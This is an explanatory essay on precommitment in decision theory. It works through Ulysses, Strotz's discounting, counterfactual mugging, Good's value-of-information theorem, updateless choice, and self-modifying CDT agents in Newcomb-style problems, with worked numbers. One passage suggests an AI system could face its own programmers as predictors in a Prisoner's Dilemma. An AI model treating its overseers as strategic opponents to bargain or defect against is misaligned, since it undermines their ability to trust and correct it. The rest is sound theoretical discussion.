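# Precommitment by self-modifying agents: binding oneself before learning decisive facts

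## What does it mean for an agent to bind itself before it learns something?

Precommitment, or self-binding, means acting now so that one's later self will follow a chosen course even if it would otherwise prefer another. The standard example comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, but he also wants to get home. He expects that once he hears the song he will want to steer for the island, so simply resolving to sail past won't work. He has his crew plug their own ears with wax, tie him to the mast and keep rowing no matter what he orders. The ropes take away his option of steering for the island, and before he hears the song he judges that he is better off without it.

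Economists and philosophers have mostly studied self-binding as a remedy for temptation. Decision theorists, including some who work on the design of artificial agents, have studied a related case without temptation. An agent expects to learn a fact that will make a certain act look like a plain loss. But by its judgment before learning the fact, the agent does better if it is certain to perform the act. It therefore has a reason to bind itself, if it can, while it is still ignorant. A person would need a rope or a contract to do this. A computer program with access to its own code might instead rewrite the part that will make the later choice, which researchers call self-modification.

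### Changed wants and new information

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, took Ulysses's orders to his crew as an epigraph and gave the temptation case a mathematical form. His consumer has a fixed stock to use up over some period. At date τ, the consumer values a plan by multiplying the enjoyment at each date t by a weight λ(t − τ), which depends on how far off t is, and adding up the results. Suppose the weights are 1 for the current year, 0.5 for next year and 0.4 for the year after. In 1956 the consumer counts enjoyment in 1958 at 80 percent of enjoyment in 1957, and plans to save accordingly. In 1957 the consumer counts enjoyment in 1958 at only 50 percent of enjoyment that year, and so uses up part of what the plan had set aside. Strotz showed that a consumer who continually reconsiders a plan will stick to it only if the weights shrink by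 the same proportion every year, so that λ(t) = k^t for some constant k. Weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64 meet this condition, since the consumer then counts 1958 at 80 percent of 1957 in both 1956 and 1957.

Strotz's consumer learns nothing along the way, because the model leaves out risk and the consumer's expectations about future means and desires all come true. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, describes the same predicament without the mathematics, giving two examples in which a person's wants change although the facts stay the same. He asks for a hotel room without a television because he knows he will want to watch the late movie, and he would even pay extra to have the set disconnected. Captain Ahab, in a film of *Moby Dick* that Schelling remembers from childhood, begs his shipmates not to cauterise the stump of his leg, although he understands the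 medical stakes as well as they do.

The philosopher Jon Elster put Ulysses in the title of a 1979 book on precommitment. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to a later book, Elster (2009) separates people's reasons for precommitment from the devices they use. The same device can serve different reasons. In *Rational Self-Commitment*, Verbeek (2007) distinguishes three cases in the Ulysses story, which he retells with an office worker who has to pass a bar called the Sirens on his way home to dinner. Ulysses may prefer dinner throughout, so that deciding in advance serves no purpose. He may expect his will to lapse and to act against his better judgement at the door of the bar. Or he may expect his preferences to change while his reason stays intact. According to Verbeek, Elster recommends a device in this last case just as he does for weakness of will. By Elster's definition, an agent commits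 itself when it acts to leave itself later with a proper subset of the options it would otherwise have had, and when this is easier than making the hard choice unaided.

None of these readings covers an agent whose wants stay the same while its information changes. Suppose two farmers know in spring that hail will ruin one of their crops, but not whose. Each would gladly agree that whoever is spared should give the other a share of his harvest, since losing everything is far worse than having somewhat less. In August the lucky farmer still wants what he wanted in spring, but he now knows that the hail missed his field, so handing over the grain would be a loss to him. Unless something binds him, he will keep it, and if both farmers foresee this, neither can rely on the bargain.

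From outside, this can look like an ordinary change of mind. Shefrin (2025) notes that economists apply the label "dynamic inconsistency" both to people who keep putting off a task and to people who plan which risks they will accept and then change their minds as events unfold. Shefrin treats both as cases of changing utility functions. The farmer, however, has the same utility function as before but different probabilities.

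The difference affects what could justify the binding. Verbeek thinks Ulysses is right to decide before he reaches the bar because he has grounds to distrust the judgement he will have at the door. He contrasts him with an eleven-year-old boy who despises girls and foresees that he will come to like them. The boy has no such grounds, since his feelings will change in line with what is good for him, so he should not decide in advance. By that test the lucky farmer should not bind himself either. In August he is sober, makes no mistake, and knows strictly more than he did in spring. If binding himself was nonetheless sensible, the reason must be what the binding was worth in spring, not distrust of his later judgement.

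An agent can also bind itself to influence other people, a use that concerns neither wants nor information. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagines a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. This works only if the seller knows about the bet and has not already bound himself to a higher price. Later writers call a contest to bind first a commitment race. The seller could also offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet.

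### Policies, priors and predictors

A *policy* assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, such as "take an umbrella if the sky is grey, otherwise leave it at home." The agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it holds before it makes a given observation, such as one half for each side of a coin still in the air. *Updating* means replacing the prior with probabilities conditional on what the agent has observed, so an agent that sees the coin land Heads raises the probability of Heads to one and lowers that of Tails to zero. A judgement is *ex ante* if it is made with the prior and *ex post* if it is made after the decisive observation. The farmers' bargain is good for both of them ex ante and bad for one of them ex post.

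Two theories differ on how an agent should choose once it has assigned probabilities. According to *causal decision theory* (CDT), it should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, so a voter should weigh only the difference her own ballot can make. According to *evidential decision theory* (EDT), it should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on its doing that act. If a voter takes her own voting as a sign that thousands of like-minded people will vote too, she should therefore count their ballots as a reason to vote. In the usual form of both theories, the agent first updates on everything it has seen and then compares the acts open to it.

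A *predictor* is a party that foresees what an agent would do and acts on the forecast. For example, a lender might read the source code of a borrowing program and grant the loan only if the program will repay.

### Counterfactual mugging

The simplest problem that brings all of this together is a coin game that Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, put to readers of LessWrong, a discussion site. A reliable and honest predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands Heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. If it lands Tails, the predictor works out whether the agent would have paid after Heads; if so it hands over $1,000, and if not it hands over nothing. The game happens once. (In Nesov's own version the prize is $10,000 and the sides of the coin are the other way round.)

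Before the toss, an agent that is certain to pay after Heads has an expected gain of

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $1,000 = $450.

An agent that is certain to refuse neither pays nor receives anything, so its expected gain is $0.

If the coin lands Heads, the agent updates its probability of Tails to zero, so the possible $1,000 no longer counts in its expected value. Paying now loses $100, and refusing loses nothing. An agent that follows CDT refuses because paying would have no causal effect except to lose it $100. An agent that follows EDT also refuses because, once it knows the coin landed Heads, paying would be evidence only that it will be $100 poorer. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* also concludes that both agents refuse. It reports an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory and AI, that a player who expects to play again should pay to improve the chance of a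 prize next time. CDT seems to agree in that case, which is why the problem stipulates a single game.

The agent values money exactly as much after the toss as before it. Only its information has changed, and that change reverses its ranking of the two acts.

An agent that hears of the game in advance could use a device Nesov describes, a contract with a third party under which it forfeits $1,000 if it refuses the predictor's request. After Heads, the agent then has to choose between losing $100 and losing $1,000, so it pays without any inner struggle. A penalty of $101 would be enough. If the predictor makes its forecast after the contract is signed and takes the contract into account, it will foresee the payment and hand over the prize after Tails. The contract is therefore worth up to $450, and an agent that follows CDT or EDT would buy it before the toss at any lower price. Strictly,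 the contract falls outside Elster's definition, since refusing is still possible and has only become expensive. It fits the wider notion in Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, where a precommitment device makes it impossible or extremely costly to depart from the chosen course.

The coin game resembles the house purchase in that the agent profits from what another party expects of it. But throughout the negotiation, the buyer would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house, and he binds himself only to influence the seller. The agent in the coin game needs a contract because it will change its mind about whether to pay.

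The predictor does not have to be perfect. If it forecasts correctly with probability q, an agent that pays can expect 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × q × $1,000, and an agent that refuses can expect 0.5 × (1 − q) × $1,000. Paying has the higher expected value when q is greater than 0.55.

A reader of Nesov's post raised the possibility of a second predictor that rewards people who would have refused to pay the first one. Another reader calculated when it would still be better to be disposed to pay. Let p be the probability of meeting the second predictor instead of the first, with a prize of $1,000 in both cases. An agent disposed to pay expects (1 − p) × $450 and an agent disposed to refuse expects p × $1,000, so the disposition to pay has the higher expected value only if p is below 9/29, or about 31 percent. One reply in the discussion was that a sensible agent binds itself to pay only in the exact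 situation described, not whenever someone asks. That narrows the commitment but does not answer the objection, because the second predictor rewards refusal in exactly that situation. The expected gain is $450 only under a prior on which no predictor but the first matters, and an agent with a different prior might have reason to bind itself to refuse.

Readers also proposed everyday versions of the problem. In one, a lottery has two tickets left at $100 each, one of which will win $10,000. You are out, so a neighbour buys one on your behalf. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Several readers felt that they would owe him the money. Others pointed out that this case is less clean than Nesov's, because you have to go on living next to the neighbour, and because nothing in the story makes his handing over a winning ticket depend on whether you would have repaid him for a losing one. Part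 of the pull to pay comes from ordinary considerations, such as having to live next to him, that are absent from the coin game.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

An agent whose verdict is about to change may or may not foresee the change, and may or may not act on the new verdict. Suppose three agents hear of the coin game the day before, and each can buy Nesov's contract for $50.

The *naive* chooser picks the plan that looks best today and assumes it will follow it. It plans to pay after Heads, so it sees no need for a contract and keeps its $50. When the coin lands Heads, it reconsiders and refuses. Had the coin landed Tails, it would have received nothing, because the predictor would have foreseen the refusal. Its prospects were therefore worth nothing, although it had valued them at $450. The naive chooser corresponds to the person Strotz calls a spendthrift, who does not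 recognise that he will later abandon the plan he makes today.

The *sophisticated* chooser predicts its own later choices and picks the best plan among those it will actually carry out, a strategy that Strotz calls consistent planning. It reasons backwards from the choice it will face after Heads. Without a contract it will refuse to pay, so it cannot plan on paying, and its best remaining plan is worth $0. With the contract it will pay, and its prospects are worth $450 less the contract's price, or $400, so it buys the contract.

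At no point does this agent depart from a plan. If no contract is on sale, it plans to refuse and refuses. If there is one, it plans to sign and then to pay, and it does both. In this sense it is *dynamically consistent*, and it still spends $50 on a device that its later self, looking at Heads, will wish it had never signed. So an agent's wanting to bind itself does not show that it lacks follow-through or has misjudged its own future. The want comes from a disagreement between the ex ante ranking of the acts and the ex post ranking, and foresight does nothing to remove that. (Some writers reserve "dynamic consistency" for agreement between the rankings themselves. By that stricter standard the sophisticated chooser fails. Strotz's consumer with the constant rate of discount passes, and accordingly has no use for precommitment.)

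Strotz treats consistent planning as second best. He thinks that under certainty, a person in conflict with his future self will always prefer to precommit if he can, and that people don't do it more often because they are uncertain about their later tastes and opportunities and so are willing to give something up to keep their options open. In the coin game, uncertainty is still a reason for caution, since the agent may have overlooked something. But the $450 also depends on uncertainty, because an agent that already knew how the coin would land could gain nothing by promising to pay after Heads.

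The *resolute* chooser plans to pay after Heads and then pays because that was the plan, even though it judges at that point that refusing would leave it richer. It doesn't buy the contract, so it has the full $450. Andreou describes resoluteness as a willingness to stick to a plan that conflicts with one's present preferences, and suggests that if rational agents can be resolute, paying for commitment devices may be a needlessly roundabout way to get the same benefits.

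It is disputed whether an agent can carry out a plan against its preferences. On Verbeek's account, Elster holds that preferring one thing to another just is choosing it when offered both, so nobody can choose against a preference and precommitment devices are the only remedy. Verbeek takes preferences to be comparative judgements of value, which an agent can act against. He argues that a decision can itself be a reason: once an agent has settled on a plan, the plan rules out certain options, and the agent doesn't reconsider them unless it gets new information. Seeing Heads doesn't reopen the question, because the agent foresaw Heads and planned for it. Evidence that the predictor is a fraud, for example, would.

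A resolute agent needs a plan to stick to. In Nesov's original version, the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, when it is too late to make a plan or a contract. Nesov asks whether the agent should pay anyway. Those who say yes defend *updateless choice*, in which an agent follows the policy that is best according to its prior, whether or not it has bound itself to do so.

### What software agents add

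People bind themselves by changing their surroundings, for example with ropes or the threat of a fine, and this leaves the way they choose unchanged. A software agent could change its own decision process. Before the toss, it could replace the code that would compare the two acts after Heads with an instruction to pay. There would be no third party to bribe, and refusing would no longer be an option, as Elster's definition requires. The agent could limit the change to its policy for this one game, or it could alter its general decision rule or its goals, either of which would have wider consequences.

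The other novelty is that outsiders may be able to read the agent's code. People can know for certain what someone else would have done in circumstances that never arose only in thought experiments, but anyone with a copy of a program can run it with the input "Heads" and see whether it pays. A commitment in the code can also be visible to the other side, as Schelling's bargaining tactics require, provided the copy matches the program that will make the choice and the other side can verify the match.

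Write access also has a drawback. An agent that can insert an instruction before the toss can presumably delete it afterwards. If part of the agent still evaluates acts in the old way, the agent has a $100 incentive to delete the instruction after Heads. A predictor that reads the code would foresee the deletion and keep its $1,000 after Tails.

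## When is it better to bind before learning a fact than after?

In the coin game, the contract is worth up to $450 because the policy of paying after Heads has an expected value $450 higher than the policy of refusing. The same comparison gives the value of binding early in any problem where an agent expects to learn something before it acts.

### The value of binding early

Write V(π) for the expected utility of following policy π, calculated with the agent's prior. Let π* be the policy for which V is highest. Let π′ be the policy the agent ends up following if it updates on whatever it observes and then picks the act that looks best. The value of binding early is

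V(π*) − V(π′).

This cannot be negative. The agent could have bound itself to π′, so π* must be at least as good as π′ when judged by the prior. An agent that would not change its later choices can bind itself to them and neither gain nor lose anything.

The argument assumes that working out and adopting a policy takes no effort. But an agent that might make any of a thousand observations will make only one, and it could waste a lot of effort deciding what to do after the other 999. The agent also has to trust its prior, because it uses the prior to calculate both terms of the subtraction. If it suspects it has overlooked something, it may have good reason to wait. Finally, the argument assumes that payoffs depend on what the agent does and not on how it came to do it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls this assumption policy fairness. A predictor that fined everyone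 who had signed a contract, whatever the contract said, would violate it.

### Good's theorem

For most decisions, binding early has no value, so the agent might as well learn the fact before choosing. This follows from a theorem the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, which shows that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it chooses. Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Suppose the horse Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything you know about the race. If each probability is correct relative to its own evidence, why should you bet by the one that uses more? *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the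 Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

The proof compares two sums. Let f(j, k) be the part of act j's expected utility that comes from the worlds in which the observation has result k. To calculate it, take each possible state of the world, multiply the utility of act j in that state by the probability that the state holds and the result is k, and add up. An agent that chooses without looking has to take the same act in all these worlds, so the most it can expect is

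max over j of [ Σ over k of f(j, k) ].

An agent that looks first can take a different act after each result, so it can expect

Σ over k of [ max over j of f(j, k) ].

Looking first is at least as good as choosing without looking, because the agent can then choose the best act for each result. It is strictly better unless a single act is best for every possible result. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that can set a separate tax regime for each US state. If it picks the regime that maximizes total income in each state, the national total will be at least as high as under any uniform regime.

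Suppose you can bet $1 at even odds on a horse that you think has a 50 percent chance of winning. Betting and not betting both have an expected value of $0. A tipster offers you a free forecast. You think he is equally likely to predict a win or a loss, and that the horse has a 70 percent chance of winning if he predicts a win and 30 percent if he predicts a loss. If you listen, you will bet only when he predicts a win, so your expected gain is 0.5 × (0.7 × $1 − 0.3 × $1) = $0.20. You may still lose the bet, since the theorem concerns only your expected gain before you hear the forecast.

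A policy is a choice of one act for each result, so the sum for the agent that looks first is also the value of the best policy, V(π*). The agent gets this value by deciding after it looks, so binding itself beforehand adds no value.

### Why the theorem fails in the coin game

In the coin game, the agent loses $450 by waiting to see how the coin lands. It would lose nothing if Good's theorem applied. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists conditions that the theorem needs. They include act-state independence, which means that the agent's acts don't alter the probabilities of the states they depend on. They also include dynamic consistency and, when there are infinitely many possibilities, a prior that meets certain technical requirements.

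Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives examples of how the theorem can fail. In one, from an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry. When asked one last time whether it is dry, he says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to make sure, but that test ruined the match.

Skyrms also discusses Ulysses and reads the story as a case of corrupted belief. Ulysses expects the Sirens' song to make him stop believing that the rocks are dangerous. If he learned now that he would later put the probability of danger below 10 percent, his present estimate would still be above 10 percent. He does not regard the coming change in his beliefs as learning, so Good's theorem gives him no reason to welcome it.

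Neither problem arises in the coin game. Looking at the coin doesn't turn it over, and an agent that sees Heads is right to be certain of Heads. Good's proof doesn't apply because its f(j, k) assumes that the payoff in worlds with result k depends on the act chosen after result k and not on what the agent would have done after some other result. In the coin game, the agent makes no choice after Tails, but whether it then receives $1,000 depends on what it would have done after Heads. The theorem therefore needs the further condition that what an agent would do after one observation doesn't affect its payoff in worlds where it observes something else.

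Skyrms proves that Good's theorem holds for CDT, but the proof assumes that making the observation changes nothing about the world except what the agent knows. That assumption fails here, because the predictor makes its forecast after the agent has had its chance to sign. If the agent leaves the decision until after it has looked, it causes the predictor to forecast a refusal and so loses the prize. An agent that follows CDT will therefore buy the contract before the toss, which is consistent with Skyrms's proof.

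An agent can also have reason to bind itself when there is no predictor. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock with a single hand that can point to any of 60 positions. From a glance, you can tell the hand's position only to within one. You can bet that its number is odd or that it is even. Each bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if you win, so neither is worth taking before you look. Suppose the hand is at 52 when you look. You narrow the positions to 51, 52 and 53, conclude that the number is probably odd, bet on odd and lose 60 cents. You would lose in the same way wherever the hand pointed, so you would do better to bind yourself beforehand not to bet.

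This case depends on a disputed view of perception. If you knew that you had narrowed the options to exactly 51, 52 and 53, you could work out that the hand must be at 52. Ahmed and Salow therefore have to assume that you can receive this evidence without knowing exactly what it is. They also discuss the objection that, after a glance, you would put most of your confidence in the central position and so make the winning bet. The coin game avoids these difficulties because anyone can tell Heads from Tails.

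### When an agent can ignore the other branches

Demski and colleagues give a way to check whether a given observation raises the problem. Let φ be the statement that the agent would do a certain thing after observation o₁. They divide the expected utility of φ into branches, one for each observation o that the agent might make:

E(u | φ) = Σ over o of P(o | φ) × E(u | φ, o).

When choosing its response to o₁, the agent can ignore the other branches if φ has a negligible effect on the expected utility within them and on the probability of each branch. It then only has to maximise expected utility in the branch where it observes o₁, as an ordinary updating agent does. An updateless agent therefore behaves like an ordinary one unless it sees reason to think that φ has more than a negligible effect in one of these two ways.

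Taking an umbrella when the sky is grey changes nothing on days when the sky is blue. In the coin game, by contrast, being an agent that pays after Heads lowers the Heads term from $0 to −$50 and raises the Tails term from $0 to $500. An agent that has updated on seeing Heads considers only the Heads term.

An agent's policy can also change the probabilities of the branches. Suppose a blackmailer reads the agent's code and demands $100 only if the agent would pay. Ignoring a demand would cost the agent $500. Once a demand arrives, paying is cheaper, so an agent that decides then will pay and can expect to lose $100. An agent already bound to refuse never receives a demand, so binding early is worth $100.

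### The odds at which binding stops paying

The value of binding in the coin game also depends on how likely the agent thinks Heads is. If Heads has probability h, a commitment to pay has an expected value of

(1 − h) × $1,000 − h × $100 = $1,000 − $1,100h.

Binding is worth $450 when h is one half and nothing when h is 10/11, or about 91 percent. At h = 0.9, it is still worth $10, even though the agent will pay and get nothing nine times out of ten. Above 10/11, the best policy is to refuse, so the agent has no reason to bind itself to pay. Demski and colleagues get the same threshold in a version where the agent pays $10 for a prize of $100.

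The threshold is lower if the predictor makes mistakes. With a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time, committing to pay beats committing to refuse only when h is below 8/9.

In a variant of the game that Demski and colleagues describe, an agent can come to think Heads this likely by watching demonstration tosses before the one that counts. The coin is biased, and every degree of bias is equally likely at the outset. If all n demonstration tosses land Heads, the probability that the next one does is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After nine Heads in a row, that probability is 10/11, which is exactly the threshold, and a tenth Heads raises it above the threshold.

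But this isn't enough for the agent to decide whether to refuse after ten Heads in a row. It also has to know how the predictor treats the demonstration tosses when working out what the agent would have done.

### A signal before the toss

A simpler example, which is not from the paper by Demski and colleagues, replaces the demonstration tosses with a single signal. If the signal is *high*, the coin will land Heads with probability 0.95, and if it is *low*, with probability 0.05. The two signals are equally likely, so before the signal arrives the probability of Heads is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5. An agent that binds itself at this point to pay regardless of the signal has an expected gain of $450, as in the original game.

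Suppose first that the predictor holds the signal fixed. If the coin lands Tails after a low signal, it asks what the agent would have done had the coin landed Heads after the same low signal. The agent can then treat each signal as a separate game:

- After a high signal, a commitment to pay is worth 0.05 × $1,000 − 0.95 × $100 = −$45, so the agent doesn't bind itself and gets $0.
- After a low signal, a commitment to pay is worth 0.95 × $1,000 − 0.05 × $100 = $945, so the agent binds itself.

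An agent that sees the signal before deciding whether to bind therefore expects 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $945 = $472.50. The signal is worth $22.50 because half the time the agent avoids a commitment that would lose $45 on average.

Now suppose that the predictor averages over the signals the agent might have seen. If the coin lands Tails, the predictor works out how likely the agent would have been to pay had the coin landed Heads, counting both signals, and awards the $1,000 with that probability. By Bayes's theorem, the probability of a high signal given Heads is (0.5 × 0.95)/0.5 = 0.95, and that of a low signal is 0.05. Suppose the agent again pays only after a low signal:

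- If the coin lands Heads, the agent pays with probability 0.05, at an average cost of 0.05 × $100 = $5.
- If the coin lands Tails, it wins the prize with probability 0.05, for an average gain of 0.05 × $1,000 = $50.

Heads and Tails are equally likely before the signal, so the agent can expect 0.5 × (−$5) + 0.5 × $50 = $22.50. (The weights matter here. If the predictor counted the two signals equally, the figure would be $247.50, which is still well below $450.)

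The expected gains from all four policies are as follows.

| When the agent pays after Heads | Predictor holds the signal fixed | Predictor averages over signals |
|---|---|---|
| After either signal | $450 | $450 |
| Only after a low signal | $472.50 | $22.50 |
| Only after a high signal | −$22.50 | $427.50 |
| Never | $0 | $0 |

With the averaging predictor, an agent that waits for the signal ends up with the $22.50 policy. If it sees a high signal, binding itself to pay would raise its chance of the prize after Tails by 0.95. Tails now has a probability of only 0.05, so the expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.95 × $1,000 = $47.50. The expected cost of paying is 0.95 × $100 = $95, so the agent doesn't bind itself. If it sees a low signal, binding would raise its chance of the prize after Tails by only 0.05, but Tails has a probability of 0.95, so the expected benefit is again $47.50. The expected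 cost is only $5, so the agent binds itself.

Each decision is correct given the agent's probabilities at the time. But refusing after a high signal improves the agent's expected result in the high-signal branch by $47.50 and worsens it in the low-signal branch by $902.50. An agent that binds before the signal weighs the two branches equally and chooses to pay in both.

Demski and colleagues conclude that an updateless agent should take a piece of evidence into account exactly when the predictor uses it to work out what the agent would have done. If the predictor holds the demonstration tosses fixed, an agent that has seen ten Heads in a row should refuse to pay. If the predictor averages over everything the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ten Heads and pay.

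### Binding is not refusing to learn

If the agent faces the averaging predictor and cannot bind itself until after the signal arrives, it would pay up to $427.50 not to see the signal. If it can bind itself first, it has no reason to avoid the signal, because its expected gain will be $450 whether it looks or not.

Skyrms describes a similar case, based on Newcomb's problem. An agent can take an opaque box alone, or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor forecast that the agent would take it alone, and otherwise it is empty. If the forecast is right 90 percent of the time, an agent that follows EDT takes only the opaque box, because it expects $900,000 from doing so and $101,000 from taking both. Now suppose someone offers the agent a free look inside the opaque box before it chooses. Whatever it saw, taking both boxes would get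 it $1,000 more, so it expects that it would take both after looking. Since taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty, the agent turns down the offer.

A free look costs this agent $799,000. If it could bind itself to take only the opaque box whatever it saw, and forecasts were just as accurate for agents that bind themselves, it could look without losing anything. It has reason to avoid the information only because it can't control how it will act on it.

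An agent that binds itself early can still use what it learns later. When the predictor holds the signal fixed, the agent can bind itself in advance to pay only if the signal is low, and it gets the full $472.50. Ahmed and Salow reach a similar view. They replace the advice "look before you leap" with the advice to make your act depend on the answer to a question, and they hold that looking first is rational only when it is a way of doing this. A policy lets an agent choose which answers its acts will depend on.

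Eliezer Yudkowsky and Martín Soto debated this distinction online. Soto had argued that an agent must weigh the benefits of learning against the strategic benefits of not updating. In his example, a coin game depends on whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd or even. An agent that expects to play has a reason not to learn the digit, although knowing it might be useful elsewhere.

Yudkowsky replied that an agent that refuses to learn or fears information did not match his understanding of updateless choice. In his view, learning something means responding to it as one's earlier self would have wanted. An agent that does this doesn't need to stay ignorant of anything, unless another party sets out to punish it for learning.

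Soto agreed. He said he had exaggerated the fear of information for illustration, and that an updateless agent can decide in advance to let a later act depend on a later discovery. The trade-off he had in mind is about which discoveries to let affect which acts. If the agent knew that the digit of pi would be useful only on a quiz show, it could bind itself to use the digit there and ignore it in the coin game. But an agent usually can't foresee where a fact will help and where relying on it will let others exploit the agent. It has to decide from its prior, and agents with different priors will decide differently.

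Yudkowsky's reply addresses the charge that an updateless agent must avoid learning, but it doesn't explain how to distinguish facts the agent should act on from facts it should ignore. The formula for the value of binding early can't provide that distinction either, because it calculates every policy's value from the same prior that the agent used to choose its policy.

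## How early must an agent bind itself for the commitment to pay?

In the coin game, an agent that signs its contract before the toss does so before the predictor makes its forecast and before the agent itself sees the coin. In other problems, the forecast may come long before the agent learns the outcome, and its only chance to bind itself may fall between the two. Whether it should then bind itself depends on its decision theory. A CDT agent has to bind itself early enough to affect what the other party does, while an EDT agent only has to do so before it finds out what the other party did.

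### An agent about to meet its copy

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an agent that will play a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player either cooperates or defects without seeing the other's move. If both cooperate they get 2 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Events run in this order:

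1. The agent has a chance to rewrite its code.
2. Someone copies the agent.
3. The agent and the copy each have a chance to rewrite their own code.
4. They play the game.

Suppose the agent follows CDT. If it leaves its code alone at step 1, two CDT agents will meet at step 4, both will defect, and each will get 1. If it replaces its decision procedure with an instruction to cooperate, the copy will contain the same instruction and each will get 2. The rewrite causes the copy to cooperate, so CDT counts that cooperation as a benefit, and the agent makes the change.

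Now suppose the agent reaches step 3 without having bound itself. Let p be the probability that the copy will cooperate. The agent's expected payoff is 2p if it cooperates and 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 if it defects. Rewriting itself can no longer affect the copy, so committing to cooperate would lower its expected payoff by 1 whatever p is. The agent therefore declines to commit, the copy declines for the same reason, and both defect and get 1.

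The same rewrite gains the agent 1 before the copying and loses it 1 afterwards, although the agent has learned nothing surprising. Soares and Fallenstein say that the agent's "optimization target" has drifted. It maximises the same utility function at every step, but it considers only the effects its acts can have from that moment on.

In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) defines a binding act as an extra option that leads to the outcome the agent would have reached by following some strategy from that point onwards. A CDT agent considering such an option treats everything that has already happened as fixed.

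The result at step 1 depends on the same instruction applying to both players. If the code could distinguish the original from the copy, a CDT agent that cared only about the original's payoff would write a program that makes the copy cooperate and the original defect, giving the original a payoff of 3. Soares and Fallenstein exclude this by assuming the two players' moves must match.

A program that cooperates has a higher expected payoff than one that defects whenever the opponent's move matches the agent's more than 75 percent of the time. If the moves match 90 percent of the time, for example, cooperating yields an expected 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an AI system could be in this position with its own programmers, who know its inner workings well enough to predict it.

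An agent that follows EDT does not need the rewrite at either step. It takes its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate too, so it cooperates without the rewrite.

### The deadline in Newcomb's problem

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) calls any problem "Newcomblike" if an act in it provides evidence about the world beyond what the act causes. In Newcomb's problem, an agent chooses between taking only an opaque box, which may hold $1,000,000, and taking both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. With a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time, an agent that takes one box can expect $990,000 and an agent that takes both can expect $11,000.

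Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, add a contract to this problem. For a fee of $300,000, the agent can bind itself to pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The penalty is larger than the $1,000 in the transparent box, so an agent that has signed will take only the opaque box. A CDT agent that can sign before the prediction does so, because $990,000 less the fee is far more than $11,000. If it can sign only after the prediction, it refuses, because signing would lose it the fee and the $1,000 without changing the contents of the opaque box. An EDT agent doesn't sign at either time because it expects to take one box anyway.

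A CDT agent may have to bind itself even before the prediction is made. Burgess, in *The Newcomb problem* (2004), divides the problem into two stages, before and after the predictor gains the information it will use. In the first stage, the agent can still influence what goes into the opaque box, so it should commit to taking only that box. In the second stage, it should take both boxes. If the predictor scans the agent's code on Monday morning and makes its prediction on Tuesday, a contract signed on Monday night comes too late.

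Soares and Fallenstein cite Burgess, who argues that under CDT, an agent should pay for the chance to precommit. With a 99 percent predictor, the agent would pay up to $979,000 to bind itself in the first stage, but up to $1,000 to stay free in the second.

The agent may not know which stage it is in. Let w be the probability that the predictor will scan the code again before making its forecast. Committing to take one box raises the chance that the box is full by 0.98w, which is worth $980,000w, and costs $1,000. A CDT agent should therefore bind itself if it thinks the chance of another scan is greater than 1 in 980.

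Binding early achieves nothing if the other party or process doesn't respond to the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare Newcomb's problem with an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes people both to love smoking and to develop cancer. A CDT agent who enjoys smoking would turn down an offer to bind herself never to smoke, even if it came before any cancer had spread or earlier still, because giving up smoking would do nothing to the lesion.

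### What a CDT agent turns itself into

An agent that expects many Newcomblike problems could rewrite its general decision rule once instead of making a separate contract for each. Suppose a CDT agent can replace its code at noon on Monday and will play Newcomb's problem twice, with different predictors. The first predictor scanned the agent on Sunday, and the second will scan it on Tuesday.

No program the agent writes on Monday can change what the first predictor saw, so taking both boxes in the first game will yield $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the chance that the opaque box is full. But the second predictor will scan the new program, so taking one box in the second game has an expected payoff of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both. The best program by CDT's standard therefore takes both boxes in the first game and one box in the second.

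Soares and Fallenstein's general rule is that a CDT agent that can rewrite itself at time t will turn itself into an agent that always does whatever would have been best according to the causal effects as judged at t. The new agent will do well in Newcomblike problems that begin after t, but will still do as badly as the old one in problems that began before t.

Arbital's *Son of CDT* uses that name for the rewritten agent, and notes that its response to a predictor depends on whether the predictor's information dates from before or after the CDT agent produced its code. Any successors it writes will use the same cutoff date. If the original rewrite happened on Monday, a successor written on Friday will still treat a scan from Sunday as too early and a scan from Tuesday as recent enough.

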